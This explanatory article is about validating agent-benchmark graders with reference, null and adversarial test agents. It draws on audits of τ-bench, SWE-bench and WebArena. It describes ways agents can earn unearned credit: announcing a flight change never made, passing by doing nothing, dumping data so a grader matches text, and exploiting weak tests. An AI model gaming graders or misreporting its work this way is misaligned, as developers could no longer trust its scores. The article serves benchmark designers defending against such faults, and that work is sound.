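# Testing evaluation rubrics with reference, adversarial and null agents

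## How a rubric scores an agent, and what the three test agents check

An evaluation rubric scores an AI agent's work on a task using a set of criteria, their weights and a rule for combining them. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, changing database records or clicking through web pages, often over dozens of steps. Developers use the scores to compare models, decide whether a product is ready and supply the reward when they train the next model. These uses all assume that the rubric is right, but some rubrics give points for work the agent never did or withhold points for work it did, and developers can't detect these errors from the score alone.

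Before measuring anything, designers can look for such faults by running the rubric on three agents whose proper scores they already know. The reference agent carries out a correct solution, the null agent does nothing useful, and the adversarial agent tries to earn points without doing the task.

### From task to score

An evaluation begins with a task, which consists of an instruction to the agent and a statement of what counts as success. The evaluators put the agent in an environment, such as a copy of a code repository or a simulated airline booking system, and let it work until it stops or runs out of time. They then have a record of everything the agent wrote and did, and the environment in its final state. Some tasks are graded on an answer in the record and others on the final state, and the two can conflict. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind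 the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes graders automatically and has a strict rule for such cases. When the database and the agent's messages both bear on a requirement, the database takes precedence, because messages are the easiest evidence to fake.

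The grader is whatever decides whether each criterion is met. A program works well for conditions with a definite test, such as whether a file exists, an account shows a charge, or unit tests pass. Programs are fast and reproducible, but they tend to reject correct answers in forms the programmer did not foresee. A judge is a language model used as a grader. It reads the criterion and the evidence and returns a verdict. It can assess a written report or a conversation, but it may return different verdicts on the same work, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human experts. Many rubrics use both. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, has 2,159 criteria, which include programmed checks (such as whether a forbidden action appears in the audit log) and judged ones (such as the quality of a response). Both kinds rely on logs and snapshots of the environment rather than on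 the agent's own account of what it did.

The usual score is a weighted average. Write w_k for the weight of criterion k, and s_k for its verdict, which is 1 if the grader marks the criterion met and 0 if not. Then

R = Σ(w_k · s_k) / Σ w_k

Both sums include every criterion, met or unmet, so R lies between 0 and 1 when the weights are positive. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, applies this formula to each task and averages the results, so each task counts equally however many criteria it has. *MyPCBench* (2026) does much the same for agents that operate a desktop computer.

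Take a made-up task. A customer wants her flight moved from Thursday to Friday, and the agent has to change the booking, charge a fee of 40 euros and tell her the new departure time. The rubric has three criteria: the booking shows the Friday flight (weight 5), the account shows one charge of 40 euros (weight 3), and the final message gives the right departure time (weight 2). An agent that moves the booking and reports the time but forgets the fee gets

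R = (5·1 + 3·0 + 2·1) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 7/10 = 0.7

Other ways of combining the verdicts give the same run different scores. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, reports unweighted, weighted and all-or-nothing scores, which for our forgetful agent would be 0.67, 0.7 and 0. Some designers multiply the whole score by a gate. In *DMAIC-Bench*, for example, which tests industrial data analysis, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reduce the reward to zero if the agent opens withheld data.

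*Autorubric* (2026) reports one set of 931 criteria on research questions in which 14% are core findings with weight 3, 51% are supporting points with weight 2, and 35% are nice-to-have details with weight 1. Core findings therefore carry about 23% of the total weight, so an answer could miss all of them and still earn more than three quarters of the points.

### How a score goes wrong

A checklist that a landlord uses to pay a cleaner can have the same faults as a rubric that scores an agent. A *leak* is a path by which the answer, or details of how the grading works, reach the person or agent under test, as when the previous cleaner tells the new one that the landlord only inspects the kitchen and the hall. A *shortcut* is a way to earn credit without doing the work that the criterion is meant to measure. If the list says "bathroom smells fresh", the cleaner can use air freshener and leave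 the bath unscrubbed, and the money she gets for the bathroom is *unearned credit*. A *false pass* is a criterion marked met when it was not, as when the landlord ticks "oven clean" after looking only at the door of an oven that is dirty inside. A *false fail* is a criterion marked unmet when it was met, as when he crosses out "carpet vacuumed" because his vacuum cleaner has not moved, although the cleaner brought her own.

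Credit can be unearned even without a false pass. The bathroom did smell fresh, so the landlord judged that line correctly, and the fault was in the line itself. Closer inspection would have caught the oven, but the bathroom line would still have passed.

Agent evaluations have produced both false passes and false fails. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent asked to summarise a chapter read the file, stopped, and received full marks for an empty document. There was no sign that it had been trying to cheat. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After fixes to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive agent program, it scored 95%. False fails therefore account for some of the gap, but the share is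 unknown.

Expert review reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues recount the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source software and are graded by running tests. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The cleaned-up version used 500 of the tasks that passed the screening, but a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

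### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, sort such faults under two conditions. *Task validity* holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* holds if a passing result means that the agent solved the task, and a failing one that it did not. Together they make a chain:

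has the ability ⇔ solves the task ⇔ passes the grader

Each link can fail in two ways. At the first link, an able agent may not solve the task because the task is broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traces seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks, including web tasks that ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. An agent without the ability may also solve the task because it can read a folder that contains the solution. At the second link, the rubric may score a solved task as a failure (a false fail) or an unsolved one as a success (a false pass).

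Other benchmarks now use these conditions. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), for instance, structures the defence of its scientific-visualisation tasks around them. But the conditions are ideals, and according to the original paper, designers sometimes cannot meet them in full, particularly when a judge does the grading. The paper therefore includes a checklist with a section on reporting the remaining flaws.

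### Why a known score tests the rubric

An agent's score depends on both the quality of its work and the quality of the rubric, and the score alone doesn't separate the two. A score of 0.4 could come from a mediocre agent on a sound rubric, an excellent agent on a rubric that rejects correct work, or a useless agent on a rubric that gives credit for empty files. With a test agent, the quality of the work is known in advance. If a script carries out a solution that its writers know to be correct and scores 0.4, the agent's ability cannot explain the score.

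Chemists test instruments this way. Before trusting a lead detector on river water, a chemist tries it on distilled water, which is the negative control, and then on a sample with a measured dose of lead, which is the positive control. If the distilled water gives a positive reading, the detector is faulty or the glassware was dirty. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks for questions that models have memorised, uses negative controls as an established way to reveal bias, citing Lipsitch and colleagues (2010). The terms are also used for agent benchmarks. In one set of checks on the graders of *Bank-World* (2026), a suite of banking tasks, five positive controls received a reward of 1 and seven negative controls a reward of 0.

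Designers may neglect to test a grading function because they treat it as the definition of success, as Chen (2026) suggests in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. Chen treats it as software to be tested, and his tests include what he calls known-answer controls, such as a run that accomplishes nothing and a run that says the right things without doing them. His audit of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, found a grading function that loads the reference solution's database to work out the expected result and never restores the agent's. The benchmark's own program reads the score before this matters. Chen's evaluation program read the database afterwards, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and a run that did nothing could have passed. It had recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs. When he replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, 2,883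 runs passed, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

### The order the three scores should take

A reference agent is usually a script and needs no intelligence. The one in *NAQD Env* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to withdraw from a task, has the answer key, so its 180 exact results in 180 episodes are evidence about the scoring, not the agent's skill. A null agent stops immediately or gives the same empty or fixed response to every task. An adversarial agent may be a script that targets one suspected weakness or a capable model instructed to find weaknesses, like the auditing agent that *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) runs on existing benchmarks. The one-page *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* accompanying the work of Zhu and colleagues has an item for each type of agent: an automatic solver for every task, an implementation free of exploitable flaws,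 and published scores for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

On a sound rubric the scores come out as follows:

R(reference) ≈ 1,  R(null) ≈ 0,  R(adversarial) well below R(reference)

In the flight example, the reference agent scores 1 and the null agent scores 0. An adversarial agent that looks up the Friday departure and announces a change it never made meets only the third criterion and scores 0.2. The *margin* is the reference agent's lead over the best known exploit, which is 0.8 here. Rewording the second criterion as "the account shows no wrong charge" would weaken the rubric, though the change looks harmless. The null agent would then score 0.3, because an untouched account has no wrong charges, and the adversarial agent would score 0.5.

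Published checks often come close to the ideal. In DMAIC-Bench, every reference solution scores 1.000 and the null agent scores 0.000. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation kit for small coding agents, graded each of 580 tasks twice before any agent ran on it, once with the known correct fix and once with no fix. All 580 tasks passed with the correct fix, and one also passed with no fix. That task has a defect worth finding, even though it could hardly change an average score.

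There is less agreement about how far below the reference agent the adversarial agent should score. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, generate computer tasks together with graders, and keep a task only if the untouched starting state scores 0, a successful result scores 1, and each of several plausible wrong results scores below 1. Read literally, the last condition would allow a task whose grader gave a wrong result 0.95. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses only rank. It counts a rubric as exploited when a dishonest answer scores at least as high as a fixed honest one. A rubric that gives the honest answer 30 points out of 100 and every dishonest answer less would pass, although its reference score is far below full marks. Rank and score level are separate requirements, and a rubric can meet either one alone.

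Partial work should score between a complete solution and a worthless one. On 142 coding tasks in *Benchmark Factory* (2026), the real fix always passes, while a comment that changes nothing, a fix for another task, and padding never pass. A fix with only the first half of the changed files passes 8 to 28% of the time.

A score out of order narrows the search without settling which condition has failed:

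| Wrong order | Outcome validity is in doubt if | Task validity is in doubt if |
|---|---|---|
| Reference well below full marks | the grader rejects correct work | nobody can solve the task as set up |
| Null well above zero | the grader credits a missing or empty result | the required end state exists before the agent acts |
| Adversarial close to the reference | the grader accepts a result that does not solve the task | the agent reaches a real solution through a leak |

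The case in the middle row is hard to classify, and even Zhu and colleagues, who drew the distinction, are inconsistent about it. They report that an agent returning nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, and that all the tasks it passed involved requests that the rules forbid. Their introduction treats this as a problem of task validity, but their detailed findings list it as a breach of two outcome checks. Their project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as a flaw in the task. Both readings are defensible. If the task is only to leave the bookings unchanged, the null agent solved it and the task is too easy. But if the agent must recognise a forbidden request and turn it down, the grader was wrong to pass the null agent.

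When the reference agent fails, the cause may also be the reference solution or the machine it ran on. Zhang and colleagues drop tasks whose reference solution fails on their own set-up, and count them as staging failures rather than grader faults.

One test agent is not enough to check a grader. *AfterVibe* (2026) compares two graders on 72 coding tasks where both pass the correct code every time, so a reference agent could not tell them apart. On the code from before the required change, one grader passes none of the tasks and the other passes 58%, because many of the second grader's test commands are older than the change and succeed on almost anything that compiles. Even a perfect pair of scores can miss faults. The controls in *Contain, Conform, Compare* test the grader, so they would miss a fault in what the agent sees while it works, such as the wrong version of Python. Peng and colleagues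 point out that their scores of 1.000 and 0.000 show only that the scorer and the reference solutions agree. The scores would be the same if the designers had misapplied the same statistical rule in both, so Peng and colleagues had experts confirm the labels separately.

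## Reference agents: checking that correct work gets full marks

If a reference agent falls short of full marks, the task, the environment, the rubric or the solution itself has a fault. Full marks show that one correct solution can pass, but other correct solutions may still fail. Audits of two leading coding benchmarks found many tasks where this could happen.

### Replaying a known solution

Designers can write the solution as a script, or do the task by hand and record their actions. In the flight example, the script would move the booking to Friday, charge the 40 euros and send a message with the new departure time. The script should have only the tools and permissions that a real agent has. A script that writes directly to the database as an administrator can show that the grader accepts the right end state, but not that an agent can reach it.

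The script needs a fresh copy of the environment, because an earlier run may have left files or records that change the result. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks in which an agent repairs a faulty business application while simulated users keep sending it traffic. It builds a new cluster of services from fixed software versions for every run, and starts timing only when every service is ready.

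The grader should then score the result exactly as it will score a model's. Rana and Ivanov (2026) made ERP-Bench with a system for generating business tasks, which they describe in *Anchor*. The benchmark has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. The reference agent, a do-nothing agent and the models under test all start from the same prepared database, and one program grades the state each one leaves behind.

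Grading outside the normal path can create faults or hide them. Chen's τ-bench results were inflated because his program read the database at a different moment from the benchmark's own program. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had to fix three configuration faults in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a benchmark of 77 long command-line tasks. These faults stopped tasks with a separate grading environment from returning any reward. A designer who called the grading function on its own would probably have missed them.

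One replay can also succeed by luck. Suppose that an unstable environment or judge makes a correct solution fail on a fraction f of runs. The chance that n replays include at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.1, three replays reveal the problem only 27% of the time, and it takes 29 replays to reach 95%.

Repeating the replay matters most when grading depends on timing or on a judge. Fu and colleagues' grader measures the application's response times and errors during three more minutes of traffic after the agent stops. They set the acceptable limits using a healthy system before any trial. If a limit were too close to normal variation, some correct repairs would fail, and a single replay could easily miss the problem.

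In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automatically builds tasks to find out why agents fail. They tested whether its judges score consistently by replaying reference solutions 225 times across 72 environments that use a judge, and the reward never varied within an environment. With about three replays per environment, the test could have missed inconsistent scoring in one or two environments, but it would have revealed widespread inconsistency. It covered only reference solutions, which should be easy to judge, and scoring may be less consistent on borderline work.

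### Reading a score below full marks

Designers should look at the verdict on each criterion, because the total can hide a false fail. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) scores agents on long desktop tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints each. On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, one false fail would still leave the reference agent with 96%, which a designer might accept.

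In the flight example, at least five faults could keep the reference agent below 1:

| Fault | Example | Sign that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | the payment service did not start, so the fee never went through | the final state lacks something the script should have produced |
| Inconsistent judge | the judge accepts the message once and rejects it the next time | the verdict changes when the judge rereads the same saved run |
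| Wrong expected answer | the grader expects a fee of 50 euros | a person working from the instruction alone arrives at 40 |
| Over-strict check | the grader wants "14:05" and the message has "2:05 pm" | the answer is right and passes once someone reformats it |
| Faulty reference solution | the script picks a Friday in the wrong month | a person working from the instruction alone agrees with the grader |

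The easiest test is to save the final state and messages from a failed replay and grade them again. If the verdict changes, the grader is inconsistent. If the verdict stays the same but a second full replay passes, the environment is probably the cause. When the same criterion fails every time, someone has to compare the saved state with the instruction, ideally someone who has seen neither the script nor the expected answer, because people tend to follow whichever they saw first.

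Some environment faults appear only on certain machines. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 tasks in this screened version of SWE-bench that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Anyone who moves a benchmark to new machines therefore has reason to repeat the replays there, even if the original designers got a perfect result.

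One way to avoid an over-strict check is to leave free-form answers ungraded. Fu and colleagues grade only whether an agent's repair of the broken application works. They do not grade whether the agent names the right fault, because pattern-matching checks on the wording proved brittle.

A replay can also help when every model fails a task and the designers can't tell whether the task is hard or broken. Huang and colleagues found nine such environments in their audit, and the reference solution passed in all of them. So the tasks were possible for someone who knew the solution. They could still have been unfair, because a reference solution may meet a requirement that the instruction never mentions.

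### Clean replays and what they missed

On ERP-Bench, the reference solution got full reward on all 300 tasks and the do-nothing agent got zero on all 300. The grader runs about 56 checks on an average easy task and 123 on a hard one, or roughly 25,000 across the benchmark, and none of them lowered the reference solution's score. A single mistaken check could have lowered it sharply, because an agent that breaks any explicit constraint keeps only partial credit from a part of the score worth 25 points out of 100.

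Fu and colleagues also accept a task into their benchmark only if the reference run passes and a run that does nothing fails. They compared their benchmark with 12 others for diagnosing and repairing computer systems, and credited none of them with checking both. But their table uses the same mark for "no" and "not stated", so some of those benchmarks' designers may have run both checks without reporting them.

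Huang and colleagues give a better idea of what such checks miss, because they also looked for faults by other means. They admit a task only if its reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, these two checks eliminated 349 candidates. A separate language model then read the instruction, environment and grader of each of the remaining 1,102, and rejected 638. In 255 rounds it found that the grader imposed an unstated requirement, and in 220 that the instruction left out a rule the solver needed. The model may have rejected some candidates by mistake, but every candidate it rejected had a reference solution that passed.

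Faults remained even after the model's review. Huang and colleagues checked a random sample of 20 environments by hand and found that one had a wrong expected value and five others had an ambiguous output format. For example, some graders required exact spacing between separators or a particular order of fields, although the instruction specified neither. These six environments make up 30% of the sample, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

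This audit is compatible with the 225 steady replays, which tested whether the judge gives the same verdict on the same work. A grader with a wrong expected value can keep giving the same verdict as long as the reference solution has the same wrong value.

### Correct solutions that take another route

A reference solution completes a task in one way, though there may be many. In one ERP-Bench task, four customers want 4, 7, 12 and 9 office panels, and there are 27 in stock. The reference solution fills the two larger orders from stock and buys 11 panels for the two smaller ones. An agent could instead buy 12 panels for the third customer and supply the other three from stock, which would also meet the deadlines and the required profit margin. Rana and Ivanov designed the grader to accept any plan that satisfies the rules and matches the best achievable result, but replaying the reference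 solution tests the grader on only one plan.

SWE-bench shows what can happen when the grader is less tolerant. Each task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submitted to an open-source project. The developer's fix became the reference solution, and the tests submitted with it became the grader. The designers kept only tests that the reference solution passes. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and the rest pass on it too. The task description is based on the original bug report, which may not mention details that the developer settled later.

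OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the screened version, SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

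The two main faults cause correct solutions to fail. One task was to improve how pylint, a program that checks Python code, handles type hints. The developer's fix had added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. That name wasn't in the task description, so a solver who fixed the problem in another way got an import error. In another task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

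The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find graders that reject correct work. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of all 500, and there may be more among the tasks it did not cover.

At the time, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice later in 2026, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were broken according to their labels. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.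 This could be too low, because the detailed reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The second audit found that some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, so correct solutions could fail. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers chose insufficient coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

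The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Weak tests can explain some of those passes. A model may also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training.

### When the reference and the grader share a mistake

A reference solution can also be wrong. Suppose the airline charges 60 euros for a change to a Friday flight, and the designer misreads the price list as 40. The script charges 40 and the grader checks for 40, so the reference agent scores 1. An agent that reads the price list correctly loses three points out of ten. Replaying the script would not expose the mistake, because the script and the grader both depend on the same misreading. This is *circularity*, the limit Peng and colleagues acknowledged in their own perfect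 scores.

The wrong expected value in the sample that Huang and colleagues checked is probably a real case of a reference solution and a grader sharing an error. Their collection only included environments whose reference solutions passed, so this one must have passed a grader that checked for the wrong value. The NAQD Env agent similarly can't reveal an error in its own answer key.

In ERP-Bench, Rana and Ivanov's system generates the instruction, the starting database, the reference solution and the grader from one formal description of a business problem, with its rules and its goal. An optimisation program finds the best solution. The four parts are therefore less likely to contradict each other, as they often do when people write them separately. But Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that all four can agree and still be wrong, for instance if the description leaves out a business rule. The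 300 perfect replays therefore show that the system translated the descriptions consistently. Evidence that the descriptions match real business practice has to come from the ten experienced practitioners whom Rana and Ivanov interviewed, and who spent about 20 hours reviewing early tasks.

Circularity does less harm when the reference defines what is correct. In 30 tasks from Li and colleagues, the agent has to reproduce the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering program. The program generates examples, six of which are shown to the agent and three more kept hidden for grading. Before a task can enter the benchmark, the reference solution must score 1.0 on the hidden examples. Since this compares the program with its own output, it can fail only if the program is unstable or the grading machinery is broken. The expected answers can't be wrong, because the task is to copy the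 program's output. However, this check can't test whether the six visible examples contain enough information to work out the hidden ones. Li and colleagues use a language model to review whether the instructions give the solver enough information.

### Finding more correct solutions

The most direct remedy is to collect solutions from people who have seen neither the grader nor the reference. If a grader rejects 30% of the correct solutions that people naturally produce, one independent solution has a 30% chance of exposing the fault, and five have an 83% chance, by the same formula as for repeated replays. A second script by the same author adds much less, since it will probably share the first one's assumptions.

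For *OSWORLD 2.0*, two people independently complete each task. They check that the instruction is solvable in the provided environment and that the checkpoints cover the main work and are weighted sensibly. This is slow, because the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

Capable models can provide more solutions with less effort. *OSWORLD 2.0* runs several leading models on each task and examines the recorded runs for approaches that the task's author did not foresee. A run that looks correct but scores poorly deserves close attention. OpenAI similarly selected tasks that o3 could not solve reliably and asked engineers to find out why.

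Models are poor independent solvers, though, if they have seen the reference solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task used. A designer who used that model as a second reference would have concluded that the unfair test accepted independent work, when the model was partly repeating the original developer's choices.

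Expected answers can also be checked without the reference solution. Many of the tasks Huang and colleagues generate are variants of an existing benchmark question, with a new setting but the same correct answer. They compared 222 variants with their originals and found that 2.2%, or about five, had a different expected answer. This comparison catches mistakes introduced in the rewriting, but not those already in the original.

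The audits for *OSWORLD 2.0* include a search for correct solutions that score too low, for example because a check penalises a harmless difference in formatting. When designers can list the acceptable range of answers, they replace the exact comparison with a tolerant one, or give a judge a narrow question to decide. They test each judge's prompt on correct work and on incorrect work that closely resembles it, because a more tolerant grader may accept mistakes. When the acceptable answers are too varied to list, they make the instruction more specific or remove the task.

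## Null agents and trivial baselines: measuring the score for doing nothing

A grader tolerant enough to accept every correct solution may also pass an agent that does nothing. Designers can check for this by running a null agent.

Real agents often end up with the same result as a null agent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports that a small coding model left no fix in 7% of its 3,212 failed runs on the main test machine. One version of an agent built on a larger model left no fix in 12 of its 30 runs. A grader that passed empty results would have counted all the runs with no fix as successes.

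### Seven policies that ignore most of the task

The empty run is the simplest trivial baseline. Other trivial baselines give responses that hardly depend on the task, and each can expose a fault that the empty run misses.

| Policy | In the flight example | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty run | stops without a word | the required state existed at the start, or the grader accepts a missing answer |
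| Fixed answer | always announces that the flight is changed | the grader looks for a form of words, or the right answer hardly varies |
| Always refuse | turns down every customer | many tasks call for a refusal, and the grader ignores the reason |
| Always proceed | makes every change a customer asks for | few tasks call for a refusal, or something else blocks the wrong changes |
| Commonest answer | always quotes a fee of 40 euros | one answer dominates the task set |
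| Random choice | picks any fee from the price list | there are few possible answers, or many end states pass |
| List everything | sends the customer the whole timetable | the grader finds the right answer and ignores the wrong ones around it |

The commonest answer is usually a tougher baseline than random choice. Suppose that there are m possible answers, and that answer i is right on a share p_i of the tasks. Then, on average,

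random choice scores 1/m,  the commonest answer scores max(p_i) ≥ 1/m

If an airline's help desk should approve 60% of requests, refuse 30% and pass 10% to a manager, choosing at random scores 33% and approving every request scores 60%. A model that also scores 60% does much better than random choice but no better than approving every request. Random choice is a more useful baseline when the agent has to act, because random clicks may happen to reach a state that passes.

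In natural-language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It labelled about 67% of one large dataset correctly and 53% of another, when guessing would get about a third, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as often using negative words in contradictions. Existing models did worse on the examples that this classifier got wrong. Testing a baseline that is given only the hypothesis has since become a common check on new datasets.

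That classifier needed training, but sometimes a program can pass by returning a constant. KernelBench tests how well agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and compares each program's output with a reference on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that for some of the functions the programs must compute, the output hardly changes across such inputs. One function takes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive fractions that add up to 1. The mean is therefore always 1/n, so a program could ignore its input, return 1/n and match the reference.

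### Why doing nothing beat a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench

The simulated customers in τ-bench sometimes ask for changes that the company's rules forbid. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's messages for required text.

In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse the request if the ticket is non-refundable. In that case the expected database is the same as the starting one, and the task has no required text, so an agent that never reads the request passes.

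The do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues ran passed 38% of the airline tasks because those tasks need no action. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. On the retail tasks, the do-nothing agent passed 6.0%. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it can reach. It passed the tasks that need no action, plus another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, for totals of 40% and 9.6%. In these additional tasks, the required text appears word for word in the database, and the grader only checks that the agent's messages contain it.

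Repeated trials widen the gap between the do-nothing agent and a real agent. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k attempts. A real agent's pass^k tends to fall as k rises, because the agent sometimes fails a task it solved before. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for any k.

These scores don't show that the GPT-4o agent was useless. The null agent passes only the 38% of tasks where nothing should change. The GPT-4o agent, which averaged 35%, must have failed some of those tasks, for example by making a change that the rules forbid. Depending on which tasks it passed, it could have solved anywhere from none to 56% (35/62) of the tasks that need a change.

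WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has similar faults. Some of its questions have no answer, and the expected response is "N/A", but the judge also accepts an empty reply. Another grader checks only whether the reply contains the right text and ignores anything else the agent includes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults of this kind inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. Fixed responses other than an empty reply can also pass a judge.

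τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, lets both the simulated customer and the agent act on the environment. This makes the setting more realistic but doesn't by itself stop an idle agent from passing, because correctly refusing a request also leaves the database unchanged. *TauIndianBankBench*, a set of 1,000 banking tasks that runs on τ²-bench's program, also checks whether the agent took every required step. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) cites its main result, which is that 6.5 to 12.0% of each tested model's sessions pass a check of only the final records even though the agent skipped a required step or made a change that nobody had requested.

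### How low the floor should be

Bathla's own benchmark has 321 tasks on Indian payments, taxes, forms, travel and customer support. He sets a limit of 25% of tasks solved for each of three agents that read nothing: the empty, always-refuse and most-common-answer agents. On 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant-payment system, the first two solved none and the most-common-answer agent solved 2. On 76 customer-support tasks, the most-common-answer agent solved 13%. Another scripted agent took the right actions in the support tasks but solved none because it replied in English and the rules require the customer's language.

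A ceiling of 25% is lenient, since a benchmark could meet it and still give a quarter of the marks to an agent that reads nothing. Most of the published results are well below 25%. Bathla reports one exception, the public set of 50 tasks on GST, India's goods and services tax, where a careless baseline scores 80%.

This baseline passes 40 of the 50 tasks despite making two known mistakes, because neither mistake affects the result on those tasks. The task set is therefore poor at distinguishing a careful model from a careless one. The baseline does read all the documents, so its score doesn't show that an agent can pass without reading them. Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 42 tasks, only two more than the baseline, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 solve all 50. According to the project's notes, only the private task sets remain unsaturated, but Bathla publishes no scores for those.

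In coding tasks, a score near zero for doing nothing is easier to achieve, because the starting code contains the bug and a test that detects the bug fails until someone fixes it. *Contain, Conform, Compare* graded 580 tasks with no fix applied and removed the one that passed. It repeated this control on the task sets used in its experiments, some of them on several machines, and none of these 728 further gradings passed. Doing nothing also passed none of Rana and Ivanov's business tasks.

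A null score of zero can be uninformative if real models score near zero too. In *NAQD Env*, an agent has a set of prepared actions and must suspend any that lose their justification, for instance when someone revokes a permission. An episode counts as exact only if every decision and every required report is right. An always-decline agent was exact in none of 30 scenarios, and three real models had only one exact episode in 3,150, so this measure hardly separates them from an agent that declines everything.

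The always-decline agent gets a perfect safety score because it never carries out an unsafe action. *NAQD Env* therefore reports safety and useful work separately. In its measure of useful work, an agent earns up to 1 point for completing an action and loses 1 point for declining one, so the always-decline agent loses a point on every action. The scoring for suspicious events similarly discourages both silence and indiscriminate reporting. An agent gains 1 point for reporting an illegitimate event, loses 1 for reporting a legitimate one, and loses 2 for each illegitimate event it never reports. Reporting everything earns a positive score only if illegitimate events outnumber legitimate ones.

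### When a safeguard does the agent's work

Many systems put a program between the agent and the world to block forbidden actions. Testing an agent that always proceeds can show how much of a good score comes from that program.

*NAQD Env* includes a trivial baseline agent that proposes every action regardless of what has happened. It made unsafe proposals in all 30 scenarios. These led to simulated violations in all 30 with the blocking program switched off, and in none with it switched on. Counting only violations while the program was on would therefore make a reckless agent look safe, so the benchmark reports attempted violations as well as those that get through.

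*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports a more extreme case in its own scheduling test. A user gives an agent a project plan, then asks for its steps out of order, cancels one of them, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent should book each step once, after its prerequisites are complete, and decline anything blocked, cancelled or already done. An episode succeeds only if the agent gets all of this right.

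Zhang, Kweon and Han tested agents with and without an enforcement gate, a program that keeps track of the plan and refuses any booking that breaks its rules. They also wrote a script with no memory that books every request. Behind the gate, it scored a perfect 1.00 when the gate had the exact plan, and 0.99 when the gate worked from a plan that a language model had extracted from the user's instructions. On plans with ten steps, two real models scored 0.98 behind the gate:

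| Agent | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Script that books everything | – | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The larger model is clearly better without the gate, but with it the two models are level and neither does better than the script. An empty run would not have revealed this, because an agent that books nothing misses every step the user asks for.

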